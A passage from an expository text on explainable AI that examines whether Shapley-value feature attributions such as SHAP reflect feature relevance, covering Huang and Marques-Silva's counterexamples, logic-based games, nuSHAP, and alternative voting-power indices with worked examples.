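Conversely, if the variance is 0, the model doesn't use the feature. Some samples are always 0 because the random value happens to equal the actual one, so a variance of 0 means that every sample is 0, including those in which all the other features are random. Štrumbelj and Kononenko needed the variance only to work out how many samples to draw. If they had printed it beside each contribution, the explanation would have shown every feature that the model uses.

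### What Štrumbelj and Kononenko meant

The Monks1 data set, an example from the 2010 paper, shows how the meanings differ. The class is 1 if attributes 1 and 2 are equal or attribute 5 equals 1. Attributes 1 and 2 have three possible values each, and attribute 5 has four. If every combination is equally likely, attributes 1 and 2 differ with probability 2/3, and attribute 5 is not 1 with probability 3/4. The average score for class 1 is therefore 1 − (2/3)(3/4) = 1/2.

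Consider a case in which attribute 5 is 1 and attributes 1 and 2 differ.

| Known attributes | Average score | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only 1, or only 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 5, alone or with others | 1 | 1/2 |

Attribute 1 makes a difference only when it joins attribute 2 and you don't yet know attribute 5. That coalition has a weight of 1/6, so attribute 1 gets (1/6)(−1/4) = −1/24, and so does attribute 2. Attribute 5 adds 1/2 to the empty coalition and to each of the other two attributes alone, and 3/4 to the pair:

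φ₅ = (1/3)(1/2) + (1/6)(1/2) + (1/6)(1/2) + (1/3)(3/4) = 7/12.

Attributes 1 and 2 are irrelevant, because attribute 5 guarantees class 1. A defender of the contributions would reply that the mismatch still counted against class 1, because someone who learned of it before learning attribute 5 should have lowered their estimate from 1/2 to 1/4. The two small negative contributions reflect this drop. Both sides agree on what the rule does. The defender describes whether a fact raises or lowers the estimate while other facts are unknown, and the critic describes which facts the prediction needs once all are known.

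Štrumbelj and Kononenko's Monks1 example shows which of these they had in mind. Attribute 5 is 2, and the boosted trees correctly predict class 1. Attributes 1 and 2 must therefore be equal, which guarantees class 1 and makes attribute 5 irrelevant under the rule. The 2010 paper presents attribute 5's negative contribution as correct, because a value of 2 "speaks against class 1".

So Štrumbelj and Kononenko had published a nonzero contribution for an irrelevant feature 13 years before the refutation, and regarded it as a success. They can't have used "influence" to mean guaranteeing. Shifting an average fits this example much better, and also fits the definition they gave with colleagues in 2013.

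### The defence that contributions summarise averages

Two papers from 2022, both published before the refutation, explain what a contribution summarises. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, connect contributions to functional ANOVA, a statistical technique that splits a model's output into an overall average and one term for each set of features. When the features are independent, as they are under uniform averaging, these terms are the same as the 2010 paper's interactions. Each term is calculated from differences between averages and split equally among the features in its set. A feature's contribution is the sum of its shares, so there is no reason to expect it to be 0 whenever the feature is irrelevant.

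In the Monks1 case, the term for attribute 5 alone is 1/2, the term for the mismatch between attributes 1 and 2 is −1/4, and the term for all three together is +1/4. The last term cancels the mismatch term, because the mismatch no longer matters once attribute 5 is known. But the mismatch term is split equally between two attributes and the last term among three, so attribute 1 loses 1/8 and gets back only 1/12. Its contribution is therefore −1/24 rather than zero.

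Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove the same result for a wider class of games, including those based on conditional averages. They point out that a feature can take part in several interactions and still get a contribution of 0 if those interactions have different signs. This happens to x₃ in the cancellation example, where its interaction with x₁ is −1/4 and with x₂ is +1/4.

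They propose "n-Shapley Values", which list the interactions of up to n features separately. With n = 1, these are the ordinary contributions. With n = 2, the explanation of the cancellation example would show both interactions that involve x₃. But the number of entries grows quickly. Ten features have 45 pairs, and a full list would have 1,023 entries.

Their results also help to show that the problem comes from interactions between features. If a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. Any feature that such a model uses can change the output by itself, whatever values the other features take, so it is relevant to the exact output. An irrelevant feature must therefore be unused, and its contribution is 0.

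If the prediction is the number the model outputs, an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero contribution only in a model with interactions. A threshold can also cause this, for example when a feature affects the probability of "yes" but is irrelevant to the yes-or-no decision.

Interactions are common in trained models. Bordt and von Luxburg compared four kinds of model on four data sets. A random forest that predicted income relied on interactions among many features. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case according to the most similar cases in the training data, also had a high degree of interaction, although it was often less accurate than a model without interactions. Models without interactions did fairly well overall, but on the more complex data sets at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. A hospital that wanted contributions to be easy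 to interpret could therefore choose a model without interactions, often losing little accuracy.

This defence gives the contributions a precise meaning, but it doesn't support Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 guarantee that no effect would be missed, because averaging can obscure individual effects. Bordt and von Luxburg promise much less, and explicitly do not claim that Shapley values are a suitable explanation for every function.

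### Huang and Marques-Silva's replies to their critics

Huang and Marques-Silva report that NeurIPS, which published the SHAP paper in 2017, rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023. They encourage people to read the public reviews. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, they answer several objections, including some raised in comments on their earlier reports.

One objection is that their results depend on a particular definition of relevance. They reply that the definition is an established one, and that a common alternative would not undermine their results. The alternative counts only the abductive explanations with the fewest features, which can remove features from the relevant set but can't add any, so every irrelevant feature stays irrelevant. The reply is correct, but it covers only other definitions based on sufficient sets, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko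 didn't use such a definition.

A second objection is that the examples are artificial. Huang and Marques-Silva point to the published decision trees and repeat that one counterexample is enough. This is a fair argument against a guarantee that covers every classifier. They add that if contributions are reliable for some families of classifiers, someone should identify those families. Models without interactions partly answer this, at least when the prediction is a number.

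The most serious objection to the counterexamples is that contributions and relevance measure different things, so a mismatch between them is not a fault in either. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that an essential feature can get a contribution of 0 while a feature that serves no purpose gets the largest contribution. They write that it would "mystify" them if contributions had a meaning that didn't mislead decision-makers. They also appeal to the ordinary meanings of "influence" and "effect".

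They are partly right about common usage. Most people would say the mutation had no influence on this beetle's short wings, since its wings would have been short anyway. But people also say that a bad reference counted against a candidate who got the job. The phrase "no influence on the prediction" is closer to the first way of speaking, so the 2010 sentence will mislead many readers. That is a good reason to rewrite the sentence, but the number still has an exact meaning, which is the average shift.

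*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* also invokes Occam's razor. It argues that since an irrelevant feature is never needed to guarantee the prediction, there is no reason to prefer a set of features that includes one. This is a good argument about which set to report as the reason for a prediction, but it gives no reason why an irrelevant feature's Shapley value, which is a summary of averages, should be 0.

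Some of Huang and Marques-Silva's later counterexamples don't apply to the 2010 method. One uses a classifier with three yes-or-no features that predicts class 1 whenever x₁ = 1. Otherwise it predicts class 3 if x₃ = 1, class 2 if only x₂ = 1, and class 0 if neither is 1. For the case (1, 0, 0), Huang and Marques-Silva average the class numbers and get contributions of −1/24, −1/6 and −7/24 for x₁, x₂ and x₃, which ranks x₁, the only relevant feature, last by magnitude.

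But Štrumbelj and Kononenko have the analyst choose a label and explain its score. The score for class 1 is 1 when x₁ = 1 and 0 otherwise, so x₁ gets 1/2 and the other two features, which don't affect the score, get 0. The ranking now agrees with relevance. The class numbers are only names, and renaming class 3 as class 30 would change the contributions Huang and Marques-Silva compute without changing the classifier. This reply doesn't work for the yes-or-no functions, whose labels already form a 0/1 score, or for regression models, whose outputs are real quantities.

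### How to test what readers understand

The 2010 text is good evidence of what Štrumbelj and Kononenko meant by a contribution, but it can't show how their readers understand the term. The follow-up experiment with students doesn't settle this, because the students weren't asked whether a feature could have changed a given prediction.

A better test would use a case in which the three meanings give different answers, such as the four-feature decision tree whose irrelevant feature x₁ gets 0.172 while each relevant feature gets −0.120. Researchers could show people these contributions and ask:

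- Does the model ever use x₁? (Yes.)
- If you knew only that x₁ = 0, should you raise or lower your estimate of the output? (Raise it.)
- Would you ever need to change x₁ to change this prediction? (No.)

A second group would see the abductive explanation instead, and a third would see only the prediction. If the people shown contributions got the last question wrong more often than those who saw only the prediction, the contributions would be misleading them as Huang and Marques-Silva fear, whatever the 2010 paper meant. If they got it right and also did better than the other groups on the second question, the defence based on averages would have practical support in addition to its formula.

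The result would matter more for some decisions than for others. For an auditor checking whether a lender's model uses sex, a nonzero contribution answers the first question. A doctor using the meningitis tree may want to know whether to recheck a patient's skin before relying on the prediction. For the patient described earlier, the contribution of petechiae suggests that rechecking is worthwhile, although nothing the doctor found would change the prediction.

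## Keeping the axioms and changing the game

In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva called Shapley values inadequate for explaining predictions. By the following year, they and Olivier Létoffé were recommending Shapley values, because they now blamed the expected-value game instead. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) traces every misleading contribution to the characteristic function. It replaces that function and keeps Shapley's formula.

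### The logic-based game

In the new game, a coalition is worth 1 if its values guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

Once the known feature values guarantee the prediction, learning another value can't undo that. A feature therefore adds 1 if its value completes the guarantee and 0 otherwise. Its contribution is the share of all feature orders in which it adds 1.

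Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same calculation in 1954 to measure voting power. They defined a member's power as "the chance he has of being critical" to a winning coalition. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this to explanations by treating features as voters and sufficient sets as winning coalitions.

In the (1 OR 1) problem, either value guarantees the result, so whichever input comes first determines it, and each input gets 1/2. The table compares the two games on this case, on others from earlier sections, and on one new example at the end.

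| Prediction | Expected-value game | Logic-based game |
|---|---|---|
| (1 OR 1) | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Beetle at the wrong temperature (temperature, two mutations) | −10/24, −1/24, 2/24 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Four-feature tree with x₁ irrelevant | 11/64, then −23/192 three times | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| x₁ if x₃ = 0, x₂ if x₃ = 1, at (1, 1, 1) | 1/8, 3/8, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| x₁ + 100x₂ at (1, 1) | 0.5, 50 | 1/2, 1/2 |

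Changing the game fixes the counterexamples. The mutations now get a contribution of zero, and x₁ no longer ranks first for the four-feature tree. In the function where x₃ chooses between x₁ and x₂, the effects of x₃ cancelled out under the original game. Now x₃ gets 1/6, the same as x₁, which plays the same part in guaranteeing the output.

### The properties they require

Létoffé and colleagues list conditions that a characteristic function should meet before anyone applies Shapley's formula to it:

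- Relevance. A feature's contribution is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant.
- Independence from labels. Renaming the classes doesn't change the contributions, as long as no other class takes the predicted class's new name.
- Use with non-numerical classes. The game works for labels such as "cat" and "dog", which nobody can average.

The logic-based game meets all three. Suppose S ∪ {i} guarantees the prediction but S does not. You can then drop features from S ∪ {i} until what remains is an abductive explanation. This explanation must include i, because otherwise S would have been sufficient. So only relevant features can add anything. Conversely, if i belongs to an abductive explanation, it adds 1 to the rest of that explanation. Since no feature ever adds a negative amount, i's Shapley contribution is positive.

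In this game, the null players are the irrelevant features. The 2010 sentence about features with "no influence" and the sentence about "any effect" are therefore both true if having an influence or effect means helping to guarantee the prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues also prove that another game gives the same contributions. In that game, a set is worth 1 if changing only its features can change the prediction. If fixing features in one order first guarantees the prediction at a given feature, then releasing them in the reverse order first allows a change at that same feature. Each order is as likely as its reverse, so each feature's average contribution is the same in both games.

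The other two properties don't need such a drastic change of game. Létoffé and colleagues tested a milder one, sSHAP, which runs the ordinary SHAP software on a function that is 1 when the classifier gives the predicted class and 0 otherwise. In their tests on six decision trees with more than two classes, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and sSHAP did so for none.

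But that function is the 0/1 score for the predicted label, so the 2010 procedure already solved the problem for these six trees, though it doesn't in general. The labels of the four-feature tree are already 0 and 1, so sSHAP would at most reverse the signs of the contributions, and the irrelevant x₁ would still have the largest contribution.

### What the new game leaves out

In the last row of the first table, the model computes x₁ + 100x₂ from two yes-or-no features, and the output at (1, 1) is 101. The expected-value game gives the features 0.5 and 50, the amounts by which their values raise the output above average. The logic-based game gives them 1/2 each, because neither value alone guarantees an output of exactly 101. An analyst would learn from these equal scores that both values are necessary, but not which matters more.

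Both games satisfy Shapley's efficiency axiom, but the contributions in the logic-based game add up to 1 rather than to the difference between the prediction and the average. A patient with a predicted risk of 51% and one with 99% have the same total, and a reader can't recover either risk from the contributions. The logic-based game therefore doesn't satisfy Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy.

The logic-based game also eliminates negative contributions. It cannot express that the high proportion of positive nodes counted against the forest's prediction in the 2010 breast cancer example. In the 2010 Monks1 example, attribute 5's negative contribution becomes 0.

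Additivity also loses most of its meaning when applied to models. At (1, 1), the contributions are 1 and 0 for the model x₁, and 0 and 1 for the model 100x₂. The sum of the two models gets 1/2 and 1/2 rather than 1 and 1, because the logic-based game for the sum isn't the sum of the two games. With the expected-value game, the contributions for the two models do add up to the contributions for their sum.

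### Choosing a tolerance

Exact equality is a harsh test for a regression model, whose output may shift slightly with every input. The analyst can therefore set a tolerance δ, within which outputs count as the same. For x₁ + 100x₂ at (1, 1), the choice of δ decides everything:

| Tolerance δ | Smallest sufficient sets | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both features together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| From 1 to just under 100 | x₂ | 0 | 1 |
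| From 100 to just under 101 | x₁, or x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 101 or more | The empty set | 0 | 0 |

A sensible analyst would probably choose a tolerance in the second row, where x₂ gets all the credit. But that choice requires knowing which differences matter in the application, and a small change in the tolerance can reverse a feature's status.

*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* contains an example of this. For the small regression model described earlier, in which x₁ = 1 fixes the output at 1, the paper sets the tolerance δ to 0.5 and treats x₂ as irrelevant. But when x₂ = 1, the output can only be 1 or 3/2. These differ by exactly 0.5, so x₂ is sufficient on its own and both features should get 1/2. The example works only if the tolerance is below 0.5. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues require exact equality for the same model, which avoids the error.

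An analyst could avoid choosing a tolerance by adding up the contributions over every tolerance from 0 to 101. For x₁ + 100x₂, the totals are 1 for x₁ and 100 for x₂, so they again reflect the sizes of the effects. By additivity, these totals are the Shapley values of a game in which a coalition is worth the amount by which it reduces the largest possible error. But in the regression example just described, the same sum breaks the relevance property, because it gives x₂ a contribution of 1/2 although x₂ is irrelevant when outputs must match exactly.

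### How nuSHAP works

Exact contributions are harder to compute in the logic-based game. For one family of Boolean circuits, fast exact algorithms exist for the expected-value game, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that the logic-based version is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. It is hard because computing the contributions also identifies the relevant features, which is already a hard problem for these circuits.

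Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, therefore estimate the contributions with a program called nuSHAP. It draws a random order of the features and adds their values one at a time until the known values guarantee the prediction. The feature that completes the guarantee scores 1 and the others score 0. The program averages these scores over many orders. The experiments used a target error of at most 0.0015 with a probability of 98.5%. An irrelevant feature never completes a guarantee, so its estimate is exactly 0, however few orders the program draws. A relevant feature that rarely completes one can also get an estimate of 0.

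The program also has to decide whether a coalition is sufficient. Proving this for a large neural network is slow, so nuSHAP checks a sample of inputs with known predictions instead. A coalition passes if every input in the sample that matches the case on the coalition's features also has the same prediction. The time for one check grows in proportion to the number of inputs times the number of features. Marques-Silva and colleagues describe the resulting explanations as "data-accurate, but not model-accurate".

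This shortcut can give credit to irrelevant features, which the new game was supposed to prevent. In the copied-feature example, the model ignores x₂, but every row of data with x₂ = 1 has an output of 1, so x₂ passes the check and gets half the credit. On the full set of inputs, it would get 0.

A related problem arises when measurements have so many decimal places that no two rows share a value. Any single feature then passes the check, so all features get equal contributions. Conditional averaging failed in the same way on the diabetes records. Marques-Silva and colleagues allow the same remedy, treating nearby values as equal.

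### The comparison with SHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on 50 cases from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 images of handwritten digits. They recorded the inputs that SHAP generated and gave nuSHAP the same ones. These inputs are better for the comparison than training data alone, because SHAP mixes values from different rows.

They compared rankings using rank-biased overlap, which measures how many features two lists share among their top one, top two and so on, giving each step half the weight of the one before. They stopped at the top five. The table gives the average overlap when SHAP's features are ranked by the size of their contributions, ignoring signs.

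| Model | Data set | Features | Mean overlap | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | adult | 14 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Logistic regression | corral | 6 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Decision tree | iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Decision tree | mux6 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | connect_4 | 42 | 0.19 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | spambase | 57 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
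| Nearest neighbours | spectf | 44 | 0.19 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Boosted trees | clean1 | 166 | 0.17 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Boosted trees | coil2000 | 85 | 0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Boosted trees | dna | 180 | 0.43 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| Neural network | Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.0 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

nuSHAP was slower on the smallest problems and much faster on several of the large ones. The times may flatter it, since it started from inputs that SHAP had already generated.

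The overlap probably couldn't have reached 1 on corral and mux6, though Marques-Silva and colleagues find it surprising that it never did. With these weights, two identical lists score only 31/32, or about 0.97, after five features. Iris has four features, so its limit is 15/16, or about 0.94. The highest overlaps reported are 0.97 for corral and mux6 and 0.94 for iris, so the two programs almost certainly agreed completely in some cases. The average of 0.84 on iris is high and doesn't fit the paper's summary that there is "essentially no correlation" between the scores.

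SHAP and nuSHAP really do disagree on the larger data sets, and Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's rankings mislead in almost all the tests. This assumes that nuSHAP's rankings are correct, which is the point in dispute. The two programs estimate different quantities, so their rankings could differ even if both estimates were perfect. For x₁ + 100x₂, SHAP would put x₂ first and nuSHAP would report a tie, and most people would find SHAP's answer more useful. Tied features also have to be listed in some arbitrary order, which lowers the overlap between the rankings.

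With small models, researchers could run a fairer test by computing exactly which features are relevant to each prediction and counting how often each program ranks an irrelevant one near the top. nuSHAP should win that test if its sample is good, because it measures relevance. To avoid favoring either program by design, researchers could instead compare how well each predicts how far the output moves when a feature changes.

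### Other indices and what they give up

Other researchers keep abductive explanations but drop the Shapley value. In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) turn the list of explanations into scores based on indices of voting power. For the meningitis patient from the earlier section, being over five is enough for the prediction when combined with either the absence of vomiting or living in a rural area.

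| Index | What it measures | Over five | No vomiting | Rural area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Share of orders in which the feature completes the guarantee | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | Share of coalitions of other features that it makes sufficient | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Deegan–Packel | Average share, if each explanation counts equally and its members split the credit | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
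| Holler–Packel | Number of explanations that contain the feature | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Responsibility | 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

All five indices assign petechiae a score of 0, compared with −0.143 in the expected-value game. All five also satisfy the symmetry and dummy axioms. Banzhaf, Holler–Packel and responsibility violate efficiency because their totals vary from case to case.

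The Deegan–Packel index is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on the axioms, because it also satisfies efficiency and still differs from the Shapley value. Only additivity distinguishes the two, and it can't be applied directly to a pair of logic-based games, because their sum gives the full coalition a value of 2 and so isn't a logic-based game. To justify giving the patient's age 2/3 rather than 1/2, you need games that don't describe any prediction.

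*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares indices for games in general and finds that the Banzhaf index, like leaving out one feature at a time, lacks efficiency. The Owen value keeps efficiency but gives up symmetry. It divides the total among groups of features and then within each group, which is useful when columns are duplicated. If three columns are all necessary and two are copies of each other, the Shapley value gives each 1/3. With the copies in one group, the Owen value gives each copy 1/4 and the other column 1/2, so duplicating a column does not reduce the other column's share.

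Naudot and colleagues add a condition they call success, which requires at least one feature to get a nonzero score if any coalition has a nonzero worth. Even the Shapley value can fail this condition in general, because effects can cancel. In games where adding a feature never lowers the worth, such as the logic-based game, the Shapley, Banzhaf and Owen values all satisfy it. Scoring features by leaving out one at a time still fails on (1 OR 1), because removing either feature alone doesn't change the output.

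Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) criticise their own earlier game in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*. They call its 0/1 scale "coarse-grained" because it treats all insufficient coalitions alike, even if one of them rules out far more of the inputs that would change the prediction. Their finer game counts the inputs that a coalition rules out, considering only those that change the prediction by altering a minimal set of features.

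In their example, any two of three features guarantee the prediction, so the logic-based game gives each feature 1/3. Changing features 1 and 2 together can alter the prediction in one way, features 1 and 3 in four ways, and features 2 and 3 in two ways. The finer game splits each of these counts between the two features and divides by 3, the number of pairs, which gives features 1, 2 and 3 scores of 5/6, 1/2 and 1. The scores again reflect magnitude to some extent, and irrelevant features still get 0.

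They offer a Shapley version and a Banzhaf version of this score, and the Banzhaf version does not satisfy efficiency. On data about reoffending, the top features were usually very similar under the two versions. But both often differed from an older score based on how often features occur in abductive explanations, although that score also gives 0 to the irrelevant features and only to them. So methods built on logic can agree on which features are relevant and still rank them differently.

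### Critics who keep the axioms

The repair accepts the axioms, and Létoffé and colleagues say openly that Shapley values are "of fundamental importance" because of their intrinsic properties. Marques-Silva and colleagues even criticize rival scores because these "are not based on Shapley values". That criticism is odd, since they offered a Banzhaf score later the same year, which suggests that they are not firmly committed to efficiency, at least.

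Their change of mind also supports Sundararajan and Najmi's point about uniqueness. Every property that Létoffé and colleagues added constrains the characteristic function, and none follows from Shapley's four axioms. So the axioms still serve as a rule for the last step, which is dividing a total that someone has already chosen.

Returning Shapley values is no longer enough to show that a method measures influence correctly, because SHAP and nuSHAP both return them and can still rank the same patient's features differently. Someone choosing between the two has to decide whether they want to know which features changed the score or which ones guaranteed the result.
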